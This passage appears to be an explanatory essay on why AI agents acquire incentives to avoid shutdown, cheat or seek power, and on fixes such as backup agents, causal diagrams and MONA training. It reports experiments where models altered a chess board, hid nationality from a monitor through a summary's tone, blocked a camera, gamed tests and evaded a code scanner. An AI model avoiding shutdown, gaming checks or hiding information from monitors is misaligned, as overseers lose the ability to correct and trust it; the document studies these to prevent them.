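The coffee robot gains by avoiding shutdown because nobody else will bring the coffee. *The Veto Variable* points out that if a goal requires an agent to keep running for some time, an earlier shutdown necessarily sets the goal back. But another agent may be able to do the job. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of shutdown, a 20-step errand and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot gained 0.074 of a coffee by disabling its switch. Suppose a second robot takes over after a shutdown and delivers one step late, and the objective counts the coffee whichever robot brings it. Walking straight there is now worth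 0.817, while disabling the switch first is still worth 0.810, so the robot has no incentive to disable it.

Whether a model can cheat at chess depends on the actions available to it. A chess program that can only make legal moves can't cheat, but a language model with access to the computer running the game can. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which models played against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and occasionally altered the board in their own favour. They were especially likely to do so when told they couldn't win by normal play. A model that expects to lose anyway risks nothing by cheating, like the ExploitGym agents with impossible problems.

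Uncertainty about the objective encourages an agent to defer to people only if asking them is its best way to find out what the objective is. The coffee robot has a reason to wait for its owner's decision, because that decision reveals what she wants. The agents in ExploitGym were unsure how the scorer would judge them and had nobody to ask, so they looked for the answer on another company's servers.

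### The coffee task as a diagram

Some of these changes make an incentive impossible, while others only make it smaller. To tell them apart, Everitt and colleagues draw a task as a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. They prove that an agent can have an instrumental incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision through that thing to the agent's score.

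In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and is deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler. The sprinkler affects the grass but not the weather, so he has an instrumental incentive to control only the grass.

The coffee task looks like this:

robot's decision → off switch → robot keeps running → coffee arrives → score

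robot's decision → route → coffee arrives → score

owner's decision → robot keeps running

In the diagram, the off switch lies on a path from the robot's decision to its score, so the robot can have an incentive to control the switch. The owner's decision also affects the score, but no arrow leads to it from the robot's decision, so in this version the robot has no incentive to influence her. If the robot could distract her or talk her out of pressing the switch, the diagram would need that arrow, and the robot could then have an incentive to influence her. Whoever draws the diagram therefore has to know what the robot can affect.

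Everitt and colleagues define the incentive exactly by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy can affect the world only through the thing in question, and the other has all the remaining effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive if the restricted copy affects the score.

This definition can give a different result from the incentive test used so far. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 0.5%, the discount factor is 0.99, and disabling the switch takes one step. The restricted copy could raise the chance of delivery from 0.995 to 1, so the robot has a control incentive. But the robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because one step of delay lowers the coffee's value by 1%. The definition leaves out this delay, which belongs to the other copy of the decision.

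The diagram is therefore best used as a first check, since no choice of numbers can create the incentive without a path. If there is a path, the strength of the incentive in a particular task depends on the numbers, which the arrows don't show. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which uses similar paths to analyse what an agent intends, shows that for any diagram with the right paths, one can choose numbers that make the score depend entirely on the thing in question.

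The criterion also applies directly only to tasks with a single decision. One can treat the whole policy for a longer task as one decision, but then the diagram no longer shows which step the incentive belongs to.

### What each repair changes

In the coffee task, the criterion separates fixes that cut a link in the path from fixes that leave the path intact and add something to offset it.

| Repair | Change to the diagram |
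|---|---|
| Put the switch out of the robot's reach | cuts the link from the decision to the switch |
| Provide an equally fast backup robot, and count its coffee too | cuts the link from running to the coffee |
| Continue the rewards in a simulation after an interruption | cuts the link from running to the score |
| Train on one step at a time | cuts the links from later events to the score for the present step |
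| Subtract points for touching the switch or for side effects | adds a link with the opposite effect |
| Compensate the robot for a press | adds a payment that offsets the lost coffee |
| Leave the robot unsure what its owner wants | adds links from her wishes to her decision and to the score |

A repair that cuts a link works however likely shutdown is, whereas a penalty works only if it outweighs what the robot gains by disabling the switch. Compensation avoids this problem because its formula calculates the right amount. The arrows in the diagram don't show whether the amount is right, since they would be the same either way. Quantilizers aren't in the table because they change how an agent chooses among plans without changing the diagram.

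Cutting the link between an effect and a system's score removes the system's incentive to cause that effect, but doesn't prevent it. In Everitt and colleagues' example of a system that recommends posts, the designers can score the system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the clicks it actually receives. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but the posts it recommends may still change them by accident.

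### Training on one step at a time

In a long task, most of the paths that matter run through later steps. The coffee robot disables its switch now so that it will still be running later. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose cutting such paths during training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions for the total of their present and future rewards. MONA trains it to maximise only

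immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, and it must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. The agent can still learn steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion to prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control only the action's immediate result, its reward and the approval. An agent trained in the ordinary way also has an incentive to control later states and rewards.

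They compared the two methods on three tasks, with the same rewards for both. In a programming task, a language model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. One problem asked for a program that decides whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. The first model could write ten correct tests that all used such triangles, and a program that always answered "true" would pass them.

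Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training produced this kind of trick. Its agents got a higher reward than the MONA agents but wrote worse programs, as measured by a separate set of good tests.

In the second task, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right answer 70% of the time and nationality always did. Hiding the nationality in the text could therefore raise accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

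Agents with ordinary training learned to do this through the tone of the summary. In one example, the summary was gloomier for an English applicant than for a Welsh applicant with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality, these agents' performance fell sharply, but the MONA agents' performance did not.

It is less clear that the monitor made the agents hide the information. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the agents still encoded nationality in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

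The third task was a small grid world. An agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Even with 20 extra steps, the agent would gain 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points.

This task also shows the effect of changing only the horizon. When approval was accurate, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When approval was very inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it still performed well without cheating over a range of horizons.

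### How much depends on the approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the published data for a neural network version of the camera task. Heath also replaced the exact approval with approval from a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
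| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most setups just once. Longer training might make the agent more useful or bring the cheating back.

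Cheating returns if the approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and based approval of the summary on how well that decision turned out. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because summaries that influenced the fixed copy received more approval.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that lists the expected answer to each test. MONA may also prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating in other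 ways.

The camera task includes a simple kind of shutdown avoidance, because an agent that blocks the camera keeps the episode going. None of the three tasks lets an agent gain computing power, so the argument that MONA would help there depends on the proof. Under the proof, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval, which could matter for the off switch. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent acts optimally if the approval exactly matches the best future reward it could expect after each action. In the coffee example, disabling the switch is the optimal policy, so an overseer who judged each step only by how much coffee it would lead to would approve of it. Most people would refuse to approve it because they also care about things other than coffee.

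### Experiments that change the goal or the horizon

In *SchemeArena*, the largest recent experiment on assigned goals, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a language model agent had a harmless short task and tools for doing it. They could separately add a long-term goal, a threat or other pressure, hints, and monitoring. Across five agents, adding the long-term goal increased covert misbehaviour more than any other change. The agents sometimes misbehaved even when nothing was added.

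This supports the view that the objective matters a great deal, but it is limited evidence about harmless tasks because the long-term goals were themselves things like self-preservation and gaining influence. If somebody tells an agent to fix a program and also to preserve itself, its attempts at self-preservation don't show that fixing programs gives it a reason to preserve itself.

Ruan and colleagues also kept only scenarios in which at least one model had misbehaved when given both a long-term goal and a light hint. This probably exaggerates the effect of the goal, since it favours scenarios where having a goal leads to misbehaviour. People who rated 40 of the scenarios for realism gave an average of only 2.70 out of 4 for whether the agent could complete the task, so some of the misbehaviour may have come from blocked tasks.

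A second experiment, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), changed the consequences of failure. It gave seven models a total of 2,800 ordinary server administration jobs. In some conditions, the instructions threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and in some they warned that somebody would review its work for shortcuts. AI judges looked for attempts to gain unnecessary access, resources or protection from shutdown. After correction for the judges' errors, the estimated rate of such attempts was between 0 and about 5% for each model. The judges caught every case when the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates don't seem to result from judges missing obvious cases.

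Azarm and colleagues designed the jobs so that seeking power would be useful but unnecessary, though in some of their examples the use is hard to see. One job was to make a server accept only logins with a digital key. If the model added its own key so that it could return later, that counted as a sign of power-seeking. But the extra key would not help it pass the test, so an agent that cared only about passing would have no incentive to add one, and we would expect a low rate of power-seeking on this job.

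The threat of termination changes this less than one might think, because passing the tests already protects the model. The threat does strengthen the incentive to cheat on the tests. Azarm and colleagues report that specification gaming and resistance to goal changes were both more pronounced than power-seeking.

Evidence about longer horizons is harder to get from current agents. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has language models run a simulated company and try to maximise its cash. Even in a version shortened to 50 days, a tenth of the usual length, every model finished with less cash than it started with. A longer horizon can change the purpose of an agent's plans only if the agent can plan that far ahead.

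### Proving a lemma on a budget

Suppose a mathematician gives an agent $300 of computing time to prove a lemma, a small result that she needs for a larger proof. A proof checker such as Lean can verify the proof, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the agent's score, so the agent has almost no reason to keep working once it succeeds.

An agent given a $300 computing budget to prove a lemma may have a reason to exceed it. If $300 gives the agent a 70% chance of success and $3,000 would give it an 80% chance, an objective that counts only the proof creates an incentive of 0.1 to get around the limit. Suppose instead that the objective also subtracts the cost of all the computing time the agent uses, whoever pays for it. If the user values the lemma at $5,000, the extra $2,700 lowers the score by 0.54, and the incentive becomes −0.44.

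The lemma might also be false, in which case no permitted plan can prove it. She can avoid setting an impossible task by accepting either a proof or a disproof, and by giving some credit for an honest report that the agent found neither.

### Running a web service for a year

An agent that runs a web service has a much stronger reason to stay on. Suppose the service works 99.9% of the time with the agent and 97% without it. There is a 20% chance that the owner will switch the agent off for good during the year, on average halfway through. The expected loss is

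0.2 × 0.5 × 2.9 = 0.29 percentage points,

or about 25 hours of service. If the objective is the total for the year, the agent has an incentive to prevent the shutdown whenever doing so would lose less than that.

Fourie argues that people should manage instrumental goals instead of trying to eliminate them, because pursuing an end over a long period makes certain conditions necessary. That is partly true here, since something has to keep the service running, but it doesn't have to be this agent. If the objective counts uptime whoever provides it, and the owner has a replacement ready that also achieves 99.9%, shutting the agent down doesn't lower its score. If the replacement achieves 99.95%, replacing the agent raises its score. But if the agent earns points only for the hours in which it runs the service itself, having a replacement ready doesn't remove its incentive to avoid shutdown.

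The owner could also divide the year into weekly assignments. The chance of shutdown in any one week is about 0.4%, and the agent would lose only the rest of that week's score. Its expected loss is about 34 seconds of service, so it has no reason to interfere with the shutdown if that would interrupt service for longer. But weekly scoring also weakens its reason to do maintenance whose benefits come months later. The owner would have to reward that maintenance directly, for instance by approving it as a useful step.

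These calculations assume that the agent keeps the same goal all year. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that even a well-specified goal may gradually shift when an agent works for a long time without supervision. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, identifies one possible cause. Software compresses the agent's record of its earlier work to save space, which can silently erase parts of it. Starting a new agent each week with the original instructions would reduce this risk.

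Small risks also add up. A one-in-ten-thousand chance each hour of taking an unauthorised step comes to about 58% over a year.

### Raising a company's revenue

The task "Raise our revenue" has nearly every feature that strengthens the incentives. Money, data and access all help to raise revenue, no level of revenue completes the task, and a shutdown ends any further gains from the agent's work. Revenue also leaves out costs. If an agent could increase sales by $6 million by spending $10 million on advertising, a revenue objective would favour the spending, although the company would lose at least $4 million.

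Scoring the agent on profit corrects this mistake, but profit includes only the company's own costs. Farquhar and colleagues imagine training an agent to make a profit using a computer. The agent discovers that it can earn money by sending people ransomware, software that locks their files until they pay. The company scans outgoing code and catches the ransomware. If ordinary training then penalizes the agent for setting off the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code would not make the step look more useful to the overseer.

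A manager could give the agent a narrower assignment, such as raising sales by 5% this quarter within a fixed budget, using only methods from an approved list. She could also accept an honest report that this wasn't possible. The target gives the agent less reason to keep expanding after it succeeds, and the deadline gives it less reason to preserve itself beyond the quarter. The agent could still have a reason to break the rules to reach 5%, especially if no approved method would work. If she also approved each step in advance, she would probably reject some profitable strategies because she didn't understand them. She would give up little profit this way with agents like those in *CEO-Bench*, which lost money even over 50 days.
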